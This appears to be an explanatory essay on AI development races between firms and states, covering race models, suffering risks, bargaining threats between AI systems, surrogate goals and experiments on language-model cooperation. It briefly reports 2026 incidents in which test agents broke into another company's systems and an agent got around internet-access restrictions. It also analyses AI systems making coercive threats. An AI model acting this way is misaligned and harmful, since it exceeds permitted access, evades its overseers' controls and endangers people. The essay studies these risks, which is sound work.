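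When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks and strong teams can be careful. A disaster is then likely only if the winner is weak, which means that all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is known, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong both are. As μ grows, the chance that all the teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. This is why learning about rivals adds to the danger in the last row of the table.

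In the second and third rows, where enmity is lower and capability counts for less, teams that know only their own capability run greater risks than teams that know everyone's. The claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more teams know is therefore too strong. Adding teams does not always increase the risk either. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, teams that know only their own capability face a risk of 3 per cent if there are two of them and 1.3 per cent if there are five, because a larger field is less likely to produce a weak winner.

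### Openness between states

This is not a good reason for states to keep their AI programmes secret, partly because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a parameter called decisiveness, which measures how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains a state little, and all states are careful. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, and it becomes more dangerous only when decisiveness is high. In an example with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous at the level of decisiveness where a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 per cent of the time.

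Their historical examples show why information about a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged that belief. The United States built its own missiles as fast as it could. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have slowed that race. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 sped up a race by publicly revealing that the contest was close, which led President Eisenhower to accelerate an American satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent. South Africa, by contrast, assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

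A more basic reason not to read the 2013 result as a case for secrecy is that its teams choose once and can never respond to what the others do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid this by "pacing", or developing no faster than safety research allows, and if one cheats, the other can respond by returning to full speed.

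This threat works only if the rival detects cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm can hide a new system until it releases it. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival reacts. When disaster risk is low, the firms race regardless of the delay, and when it is high, they can sustain pacing regardless. At intermediate levels of risk, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh study firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

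Openness can therefore speed up a race when there is no agreement, because two states that reveal their progress may discover that they are nearly level. Once they have agreed to slow down, however, each needs the same information to know that the other is complying. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, warning that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements require.

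### When unsafe development spreads

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team works out its best response to all the others. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers instead tend to copy strategies that earn more. They race repeatedly in pairs. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and some start out safe and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round. Ignoring the rules makes a developer faster by a factor s, but brings a risk p of a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

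If the final prize is close and far more valuable than any income along the way, the result depends almost entirely on s and p. Two unsafe developers share the prize sooner than two safe ones would, which makes it worth s times as much per round, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if p is greater than 1 − 1/s.

For safety to spread through imitation as well, the risk p must be higher. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one. As before, it gets this s times faster, but only with probability 1 − p. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind of opponent, being unsafe has the higher expected payoff unless p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

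Between these two thresholds, unsafe practices spread even though developers would be better off if all took precautions. If skipping precautions makes a developer 50 per cent faster, this happens when the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent. Fear of disaster keeps developers careful without outside help only when the risk is above 78 per cent.

Han and colleagues find that unsafe development is better for the group when the risk is below 33 per cent, a range they call the "innovation zone". The label is reasonable for a product whose failure ruins the company that made it, but it makes no sense for a technology that could kill everyone, because they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. They found the same thresholds when the racers share the damage, but that version also leaves out everyone outside the race. If those people were counted, unsafe development could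 be bad for humanity at a risk far below 33 per cent, and the range in which developers choose it anyway would be wider than in the model.

Han and colleagues also included a simple form of regulation, in which an unsafe developer may be caught and lose its income for that round. This penalty matters in long races, where most of the money comes from intermediate products. It has almost no effect when the final prize is near, because a developer that is caught can still collect the prize. Neither threshold depends on the penalty.

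The model's population is large and evenly connected, unlike the real AI industry. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the model on networks in which a few developers have many competitors and most have few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common, and they suggest that regulators could influence the whole population by focusing on a minority of developers. This approach may help a government that oversees many companies, but it is hard to apply to a contest between two great powers.

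### When safer technology leads to more risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that advances in safety research do not always reduce the danger of a race. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of it. The most powerful version it knows how to build offers the best chance of a decisive advantage, but also the greatest risk of a disaster for both states. A weaker version is safer because the state understands it better.

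Making the most powerful version somewhat safer reduces the risk of each use, but it also makes states more willing to use it. In an example with fairly low enmity (0.3), Stafford and colleagues find that both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind may wait, and above 20 per cent both can be more cautious. A safety advance that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, although a much larger advance would make it less likely.

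Safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter enemies. They are already willing to deploy their most dangerous systems, so making those systems safer usually helps. The risk is greater between moderate rivals who have so far held back from deploying such systems, which matters for proposals to share safety research.

Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the 2013 model's finding that a larger lead always makes the race safer. In their model, a state that is behind can still win by deploying its AI before it fully understands it. If enmity is high and the state's technology is good enough to give it a real chance, it takes that gamble, and the risk falls if it catches up. If it is too far behind to have much chance, or does not much mind losing, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous as the gap closes. It is therefore unclear whether the world is safer when the United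 States is six months ahead of China or when they are level.

### What cooperation could change

Reducing enmity is the most promising way to lower the risk. In the 2013 model, reducing enmity always lowers any risk that exists, and Stafford and colleagues find that it never increases the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that nations could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims. Merging projects would also help in most cases by reducing the number of teams.

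States and companies could also lower enmity by sharing the winnings, even if they like each other no better. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the 2013 model a promise by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits. If all the rivals value the causes that receive the money as much as they would value keeping it, a promise to donate half has the same effect on safety as halving enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, that promise reduces the risk from 80 to 60 per cent, and a promise to donate 80 per cent would remove it. The effect is weaker if the rivals value the causes less. The promise also has to be credible, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break it.

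Cooperation can do little to change μ, which depends mostly on the technology, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring lines of research in which developers gain little by taking risks.

The size of the lead, Δ, complicates the case for cooperation. The leader's safety depends on Δ/e, so doubling its lead improves safety as much as halving enmity, e. A government could cite the model to support export controls that hold a rival back, but such measures may also make the rival more hostile. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the risk stays at 50 per cent. And if Stafford and colleagues are right about capable laggards, a lead large enough to frighten a rival but too small to make it give up could increase the danger.

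Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, however slowly they work, but the 2013 model assumes that a developer can be as safe as it likes if it is willing to go slower. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a race leaves less time to study AI systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones arrive, and that competition draws researchers and computing power away from safety. If so, a joint slowdown could achieve more than the 2013 model implies, because it would give developers time to discover precautions as well as a reason to use them.

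### Competitive pressure at AI companies

Nobody has measured enmity or safety levels at a real AI developer, but some of the companies' conduct in 2026 can be compared with the models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its systems become more capable. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

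This closely resembles the leader's rule in the 2013 model, where a team can be only as cautious as its lead allows. It shows that competitors affected what Anthropic was willing to promise, but not that the company then spent less on safety or would have kept its old promise when the time came.

Other events that year fit the model less well. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks after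 incidents of its own.

The 2013 model cannot represent such pauses because its teams decide only once. They fit better in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm that thinks the risk is high enough will slow down for a while even if its rival does not. An incident could cause such a slowdown by raising the firm's estimate of the risk. But after its agents attacked another company, OpenAI also had to consider customers, regulators and courts, and may have paused because of them. The pauses show that firms can hold back despite competition, at least for a few weeks.

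In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. We would expect this from companies that want a slower race but are afraid to slow down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, both firms racing and both firms pacing are stable outcomes, and both firms prefer pacing. Yet a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start, so it does not slow down. The companies may also support a slowdown out of self-interest. Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

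### From companies to states

The companies' conduct is better evidence about the pressure on firms than about the pressure on governments. These firms are in the same country and under the same laws. A firm that loses the race loses money and perhaps its independence, whereas a state might fear for its survival, which would increase enmity between the rivals and lead them to take greater risks. But a government does not have to satisfy investors and can wait for years if it feels secure. We cannot learn from company behaviour which of these differences matters more. It is still indirect evidence about states, because the United States and China currently depend on companies to build their most advanced AI, and those companies would bring their habits into any national project. Whether governments would choose to race at all is a separate question.

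The atomic bomb is the closest historical parallel that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer. Early in the research, when nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need, American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results on nuclear fission. As success seemed more certain, the Americans turned to secrecy and spent far more, partly because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

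This is good evidence that fear of a rival can make a state hurry, but weaker evidence that it made the United States careless. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations and tests. Some physicists remained uneasy until the first test in 1945, but by then the team had shown that this was improbable. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose their cases to illustrate a model they had already built. A proper test would need to include races in which hostile states stayed careful, and cases in which states took similar risks without a rival.

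## How hostility and conflict could cause astronomical suffering

Armstrong and colleagues' race model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but real enemies sometimes hate each other that much. Such enemies could cause immense suffering with AI systems that do exactly what their makers want, and more safety work would not stop them.

DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by cause, following the researcher Tobias Baumann. An incidental s-risk is a side effect, as when a civilisation runs its economy on artificial minds that happen to suffer. An agential s-risk is one that someone brings about on purpose, out of cruelty or to carry out a threat. A natural s-risk, such as the suffering of wild animals on other planets, arises without any human or machine causing it. Rivalry between states has little effect on natural suffering, but it could plausibly add to incidental and agential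 s-risks.

Hostility and conflict could also affect what kind of superintelligence comes into being. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that a superintelligence might become a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. A singleton with humane goals could end cruelty and exploitation everywhere, but one with the wrong goals could create far more suffering than any human tyrant. Sotala and Gloor expect work against arms races to help prevent such suffering, because a race makes it harder to give AI the right goals.

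### Why rational parties fight

War destroys things that both sides value, so even selfish rivals should prefer a deal. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would do 10 worth of damage to each of them. Fighting is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to either state, so any split that gives each more than 40 is better for both than war. These splits lie between 40–60 and 60–40, a range as wide as the damage to both states combined, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

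*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, starts from three explanations of why parties fight, which the political scientist James Fearon defended in 1995. The parties may have private information about their strength and a reason to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to a settlement, or they may want something they cannot divide.

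Private information can lead to war. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 and each would lose 10 by fighting, but one state does not know how strong its rival is. An ordinary rival would have an even chance of winning, so it would accept 40. A strong rival would have a 70 per cent chance, so it would fight if offered less than 60. The state can offer 60, which either kind of rival would accept, and keep 40 for certain. If it offers 40, it keeps 60 when the rival is ordinary, but when the rival is strong it gets a war worth 30 − 10 = 20. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that the rival is strong, the low offer is worth 50 on average, so it makes the low offer. A quarter of the time, this leads to a war that both sides would have avoided if the state had known its rival's strength. The strong rival cannot prevent the war by announcing its strength, because an ordinary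 rival would say the same to get 60.

States can also go to war when neither has any secrets. Suppose two equally strong states dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. One will soon have an AI system that raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent, and the territory yields nothing until then. The rising state promises an even split, but once it has the system, a war is worth 70 to it, so it will insist on at least 70 and leave its rival no more than 30. The rival attacks now because it can expect 40 from doing so. Both would have preferred a lasting even split, but the rising state had no way to commit itself to keeping its promise. The intelligence explosion that worried Shulman and Armstrong would be an extreme case of such a shift in power.

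Clifton doubts that indivisible stakes can explain much conflict, and uses an example by the political scientist Robert Powell to show why. If two states agree on the odds of winning a war, they can let a simulated war decide who gets the whole territory. Each state then has an expected value of 50, instead of 40 from a real war, because they avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser of the simulation gets nothing if it accepts the result, and could still start a real war with an expected value of 40. The method therefore works only if both states can commit to the result.

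AI might make both of the remaining problems easier to solve. If AI systems can inspect each other's inner workings, they may have fewer secrets. If they can modify themselves, they may be able to make promises they cannot break, but the same ability would let them make threats they cannot back out of.

### Threats between AI systems

Sotala and Gloor describe how a threat could lead to astronomical suffering. Two powerful AI systems come into conflict, and one of them cares about suffering. Its opponent threatens to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless that system gives way. To make the threat believable, the opponent has bound itself to carry it out. The system that cares about suffering may have bound itself never to give in, to discourage blackmail. In that case, the opponent creates the suffering minds, although it gains nothing and both systems would have preferred almost any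 compromise.

Clifton compares this danger to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1, but if neither swerves, each loses 10. When neither knows what the other will do, each can balance the risks by driving straight 10 per cent of the time, so they crash in one game out of 100. If each would lose 1,000 in a crash instead of 10, each drives straight only once in 1,000 games, and they crash once in a million. Rational players thus become more cautious as the possible disaster gets worse.

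That caution disappears if a driver can visibly throw away the steering wheel, because the other driver then has to swerve. Each driver wants to do this first, and if both do it at once, they crash, no matter how terrible the crash is. Clifton calls such a contest a commitment race and warns that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might enter one. Openness between rival states may let one detect the other's preparations for a dangerous commitment in time to object, but it also makes commitments more tempting, because a commitment only puts pressure on a rival that can see it.

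AI systems could also fail to reach a deal because they have different ideas of fairness. In the territorial dispute, a system that insists on 58 and one that insists on 50 will fight, although accepting either demand would have left both sides better off than war. DiGiovanni thinks this is more likely if laboratories train their systems independently, since the systems may then have incompatible bargaining standards.

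Nobody has observed an AI threaten to create suffering minds. For one to do so, artificial minds would have to be able to suffer, a powerful system would have to care whether they did, and its opponent would have to find the threat worth making, all of which are uncertain. Bargaining theory explains how rational parties could end up carrying out threats that hurt everyone, but not how often they would. Clifton also grants that AI systems may not behave like the rational parties in these models. However, human leaders with powerful AI tools could make the same mistakes, so the danger does not depend entirely on autonomous machines.

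### Surrogate goals

In 2017, Baumann proposed surrogate goals as a safeguard against such threats. Suppose a shopkeeper lets an AI agent run her business, and a competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking her unless she leaves the market. She could tell the agent beforehand to treat the competitor burning $100 as exactly as bad as the competitor spending it on those advertisements. The competitor can then threaten to burn its own money instead, which costs it the same and puts the same pressure on the agent. If the agent refuses and the competitor carries out this threat, the shopkeeper loses nothing.

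Similarly, developers might give an AI that cares about suffering a second concern, such as preventing the destruction of some worthless object. Someone carrying out a threat against the AI would then destroy the object instead of creating minds in agony. The threatener would be no worse off, so it would have no reason to oppose this change, though it might oppose making the AI refuse to give in to any threat. The developers also would not have to work out who has the stronger bargaining position.

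However, the threatener has to believe that the AI cares about the object, even though the AI's owner does not. If the AI cares equally about the object and what its owner values, the threatener has no particular reason to choose the harmless threat. Developers could make the AI slightly less willing to give in to harmful threats, but a threatener that did not know about the surrogate goal would then face a more stubborn opponent and might carry out a harmful threat.

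In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can respond to surrogate threats in the intended way. They wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. Each scenario also has a version in which the threatener will burn an equal sum of money, and one with a pointless threat, such as baking pineapple pizzas. They wanted a model with the surrogate goal to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one, and they sampled 20 answers per scenario to test this.

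They compared several methods. The simplest was to explain the surrogate goal in the model's instructions. Another was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour. They also divided the task into three separate requests, in which the model first decided whether the scenario contained a money-burning threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. In a variant, they fine-tuned a model for the rewriting step.

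Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step procedure was nearly as close, and instructions alone did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues tested for these with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, because an agent should not start opposing money burning in other contexts, such as art. The three-step procedure shifted the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points at most, compared with about 9 for fine-tuned models. GPT-3.5, one of the weaker models, refused the rewriting step so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results.

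These results are encouraging about the easier half of the problem, getting an agent to behave as its owner intends. But the agents could only give in or refuse, and the models, which also included Claude 3 Opus, were old by 2026. More importantly, the experiment did not test credibility, because it included no threatener who had to be convinced that the agent cared about burning money.

Sotala and Gloor suggested a different safeguard, a simple "fallback goal" that takes over if the attempt to give an AI good goals fails. They warned that if the fallback goal were reducing suffering, rival AI systems could coerce the AI by creating suffering. Any system whose goals include reducing suffering is vulnerable to this kind of blackmail, so humane goals are not enough for safety in a world with several powerful AI systems.

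### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers can already watch language models cooperate and bargain, though only in games with trivial stakes. The largest of these experiments, reported in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies, in 51,906 trials. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, usually played for ten rounds. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The options had neutral labels so that the models could not simply choose the one that sounded nicer.

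The models were similarly good at coordinating and at thinking strategically, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play the game once. Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. The cooperation rate of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over several generations, while that of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Affonso's comparison of the two OpenAI models exaggerates the change between generations, because Nano models are smaller than Mini ones, but GPT-5 Mini still cooperated only 6.3 per cent of the time.

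Some of this cooperation is fragile and breaks down in the last round, when players can defect without fear of retaliation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and in more than half of the games up to round nine, but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that Claude might value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it might not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. The difference would matter a great deal if AI systems one day became too powerful to punish.

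Affonso also found that models that cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma do not necessarily demand less when they bargain. In games between different models, average demands were between 32 and 51 per cent of the prize, whatever a model's cooperation rate. The two traits may still be somewhat related, since Affonso reports that Anthropic's models demanded less than OpenAI's newest ones. But a government could not infer from a model's cooperation in one game that it would bargain safely.

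Smaller experiments suggest that more capable agents will not automatically cooperate more. In public goods games, where each player can contribute to a common pot or keep its money and still benefit from what others put in, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were less cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. In one set of results, the cooperation rate of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, fell from 99 per cent with one round of history to 25 per cent with 80, though not steadily. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, almost always cooperated at every length. A longer memory might lead some agents to keep retaliating for past offences, while having no effect on others.

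Competition does not always make agents less cooperative either. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested three models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that two of them sustained cooperation best when they met repeatedly and their groups competed with each other. People also often cooperate more when they face an outside enemy. This is hardly an argument for rivalry between states, which have more at stake than points in a game.

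All these agents played for points or imaginary money and had no power over anyone, so the experiments tell us little about how likely a disastrous conflict is. They do give reason to test how AI systems bargain, and to repeat the tests whenever a developer releases a new version.

### Peace between states and safe bargaining between machines

A treaty between the United States and China would not determine how their AI systems bargain with each other, because a system's behaviour depends on its training and instructions. Two friendly governments could both rely on systems that insist on incompatible terms or make commitments too early. A company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would have ended up with a far less cooperative negotiator, even though its own intentions had not changed. AI systems may also remain in use after good relations between their makers have ended.

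Conversely, states can make bargaining safer even while they remain hostile. A surrogate goal does not require the two sides to like or generally trust each other, as long as each can check the goals of the other's AI. Good relations would make these checks easier, let developers agree on common standards of fairness, leave more time for testing, and reduce the number of disputes the systems have to settle. Even with good relations, however, making bargaining safe would still require technical work.

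### Hatred, revenge and malevolent leaders

Some people would use AI to cause suffering even if they had nothing to gain by bargaining. Many people believe that those who break basic moral rules deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them, and DiGiovanni notes that hostility towards outsiders can strengthen this belief. A long and bitter conflict could create public demand to punish the enemy. If a government could run human-like minds on computers, it could punish those minds for thousands of years, and a ruler might do so to display his power.

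AI systems might become vengeful themselves. DiGiovanni suggests that training could favour a willingness to hurt opponents, much as evolution may have done in humans, or that systems could learn vengefulness from human writing. A near miss, in which an AI has almost the right values, might also cause suffering without any hatred.

A malevolent leader could cause astronomical suffering even without a grievance. Psychologists have found that sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). DiGiovanni infers that people who enjoy hurting others may be unusually eager to seek power and unusually good at getting it. Rivalry between states could help them, because frightened citizens may tolerate secrecy, emergency powers and ruthlessness that they would otherwise reject. With loyal AI systems, such a leader would also depend less on soldiers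 and officials who might refuse orders, and might be able to stay in power permanently. The evidence on personality doesn't cover international rivalry, so the claim that rivalry would help such people is conjecture.

History offers firmer evidence that people are capable of organised cruelty. Nazi Germany carried out most of the Holocaust during a world war. Sotala and Gloor mention Roman audiences, who watched forced fights to the death as entertainment, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders had dissenters tortured. But every past atrocity had limits. Death ended the victims' suffering, the perpetrators grew old, and enemies or the police could often stop them. The historical record falls far short of showing that AI would remove these limits and that somebody would then cause suffering on a cosmic scale.

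### When concern for artificial minds costs speed

States could cause even more suffering without hating anyone. If artificial workers learn faster through something like pain, as in Daniel's paperclip example, a government that stops to investigate whether its workers suffer, or pays for a gentler design, falls behind a rival that does neither. Both governments then have reason to choose the faster design, and whole economies may depend on it by the end of their contest.

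Sotala and Gloor think that pain may have evolved because it is the simplest way to steer behaviour, so the designers of artificial workers might also use it. They also cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's proposal that negative emotions trigger specific reactions, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration. An AI that wanted its workers to do fixed tasks might therefore find fear more useful than joy. Scientific and military research could cause further suffering. DiGiovanni suggests that civilisations might simulate each other in detail to avoid harmful encounters, and that the simulated beings might be able to suffer. A civilisation that fears its neighbours would have more reason to run such simulations.

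Rivalry would make the most difference if artificial workers that do not suffer were slightly less productive than those that do. The loss would then be small enough for states at peace to accept, but large enough to make a state lose a race. If workers that do not suffer were just as productive, even bitter rivals could use them, and if they were far less productive, a peaceful civilisation might refuse to use them too. Nobody knows which case is realistic, or whether simple artificial workers could suffer at all. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, for example, thinks that suffering may require a specific kind of self-model, which many programs would lack.

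People have tolerated a great deal of suffering when it was profitable and the victims had no power. Traders shipped close to 12 million Africans across the Atlantic into slavery, and in 2012 humans slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food, many of them from factory farms. Most of those responsible wanted labour, sugar or cheap meat, not suffering itself. Ben West, whose essay Sotala and Gloor discuss, finds some hope in this because people who are "not evil, just lazy" will stop being cruel when a kinder method becomes cheaper. Machines reduced the demand for slaves, and meat grown from cells might one day reduce the demand for factory farming.

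These precedents are better evidence that neglect causes large-scale suffering than that rivalry between states does. Factory farming spread in rich countries that were at peace, under pressure from commercial competition and consumer demand for low prices. An agreement that ended the AI arms race could leave companies under similar pressure to neglect the welfare of artificial minds, unless it also covered how companies treat them.

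### Baumann's risk factors

Since nobody can predict the exact course of an s-risk, Baumann looked for general conditions that would make one more likely or more severe. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019), he named four:

- advanced technology, especially the ability to settle space
- a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, whether from ignorance, indifference or competitive pressure
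- weak security and law enforcement against those who want to do harm
- values that diverge sharply, combined with polarisation

International rivalry could worsen all of these risks. A race brings powerful technology sooner and leaves less time for precautions. Hostile states struggle to work together to police dangerous actors, and they are less willing to compromise with people whose values they despise.

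Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one. When just one is present, other features of society can partly make up for it. If the government of a technologically advanced world seeks a fair compromise between its citizens' values, even a small minority that cares about suffering can achieve a lot, because avoiding much of the suffering would take few resources. In a deeply divided world, a few enforced rules, such as a ban on deliberate harm and on threats of harm, might still prevent the worst outcomes. When all the factors are present, none of these protections works well.

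Suppose, for example, that the risk is 1 unit with no factors present and that each factor doubles it. Removing one of four factors would then lower the risk from 16 units to 8, whereas removing the only factor would lower it from 2 to 1. On this view, cooperation would be most valuable where much else was going wrong, which is also where states would find it hardest to achieve. However, Baumann's claim is a guess, and the doubling is only an illustration. The factors also overlap, since polarisation is itself a reason for weak law enforcement and for a lack of effort against s-risks.

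### Strong defences and cruel rulers

Baumann argues that, for s-risks, strong defences may be even more dangerous than strong offensive weapons, because rulers whom nobody can attack need not fear punishment. He disagrees here with strategists, who usually welcome technology that favours the defender because it makes each side less tempted to strike first. He imagines a civilisation spread across galaxies so far apart that no region can invade another, which would leave nobody able to stop a ruler from torturing the minds in his own region.

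Humans might even choose an arrangement that looks fair and peaceful but could result in astronomical suffering. Sotala and Gloor consider what would happen if the makers of the first superintelligence had it give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what goes on there. Among billions of owners, some would almost certainly be cruel.

The objection assumes that fear of attack restrains cruel rulers today, but it often does not. States seldom go to war to stop atrocities abroad, and many rulers use a foreign threat to justify repression at home. Strong defences would also remove some causes of conflict. In the example of the rising power, the weaker state attacks because it has a good chance of winning now, and it would have much less reason to if no attack could succeed. For the next few decades, while states share one planet and can still hurt each other through trade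 and sanctions, the stabilising effect of strong defences may well matter more.

Baumann's argument becomes stronger as civilisation spreads out, and it also applies to blackmail. Defences can keep out an invader, but they cannot stop a ruler from carrying out a threat against simulated victims on computers at home. The target could neither rescue the victims nor retaliate. Secure borders and a promise not to interfere would therefore do little alone against this kind of s-risk. States would also need to establish rules against deliberate cruelty within their own territory while they could still enforce them on one another.

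## When rival states have reason to cooperate

A government will agree to slow down, and keep its word, only if it expects to do better that way than by racing. Advocates of an American race to superintelligence believe the United States would do better by racing, whatever China did. Whether they are right depends largely on how dangerous it is to race alone.

### Two games that differ by one number

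Suppose two equally matched states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 1 to a state, losing 0.2, and an AI disaster 0. If both hold back, each gets 0.7. If both race, there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and each is equally likely to win if disaster is avoided. The average of winning and losing is 0.6, so each state's expected payoff is half of that, or 0.3. A state that races alone is sure to win if it avoids disaster, and it can take more care. If its risk of disaster is 20 per cent, its expected payoff is 0.8, and that of the state that held back is 0.16.

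These payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma. By racing, a state gets 0.8 instead of 0.7 if its rival holds back, and 0.3 instead of 0.16 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 0.3, although both could have had 0.7 by holding back. Promises to hold back do not help, because each state would gain by breaking its own.

Suppose instead that racing alone carries a 40 per cent risk of disaster. Racing alone then yields only 0.6, so a state that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none leaves to chase a hare. Mutual restraint is stable, but so is a mutual race, because a state that holds back alone gets just 0.12.

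| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if racing alone has a 20% risk | Payoff if racing alone has a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Race | Hold back | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Hold back | Race | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Race | Race | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Once the risk of racing alone passes 30 per cent, a state does better to hold back if its rival does too. At a risk of 40 per cent, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is at least 64 per cent likely to do the same. If mutual restraint were worth 0.9 instead of 0.7, a likelihood of 38 per cent would be enough.

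Both governments also have to see the danger. If Washington puts the risk of racing alone at 40 per cent and Beijing puts it at 20, Beijing would race against a restrained United States. Knowing this, Washington would race too.

### How the reasons for racing count against it

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They grant the two premises that the case for racing rests on. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, meaning its AI improves too fast for rivals to keep up and can defeat their nuclear deterrents. The other is that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They do not try to show that superintelligence is near, or how likely its makers are to lose control of it.

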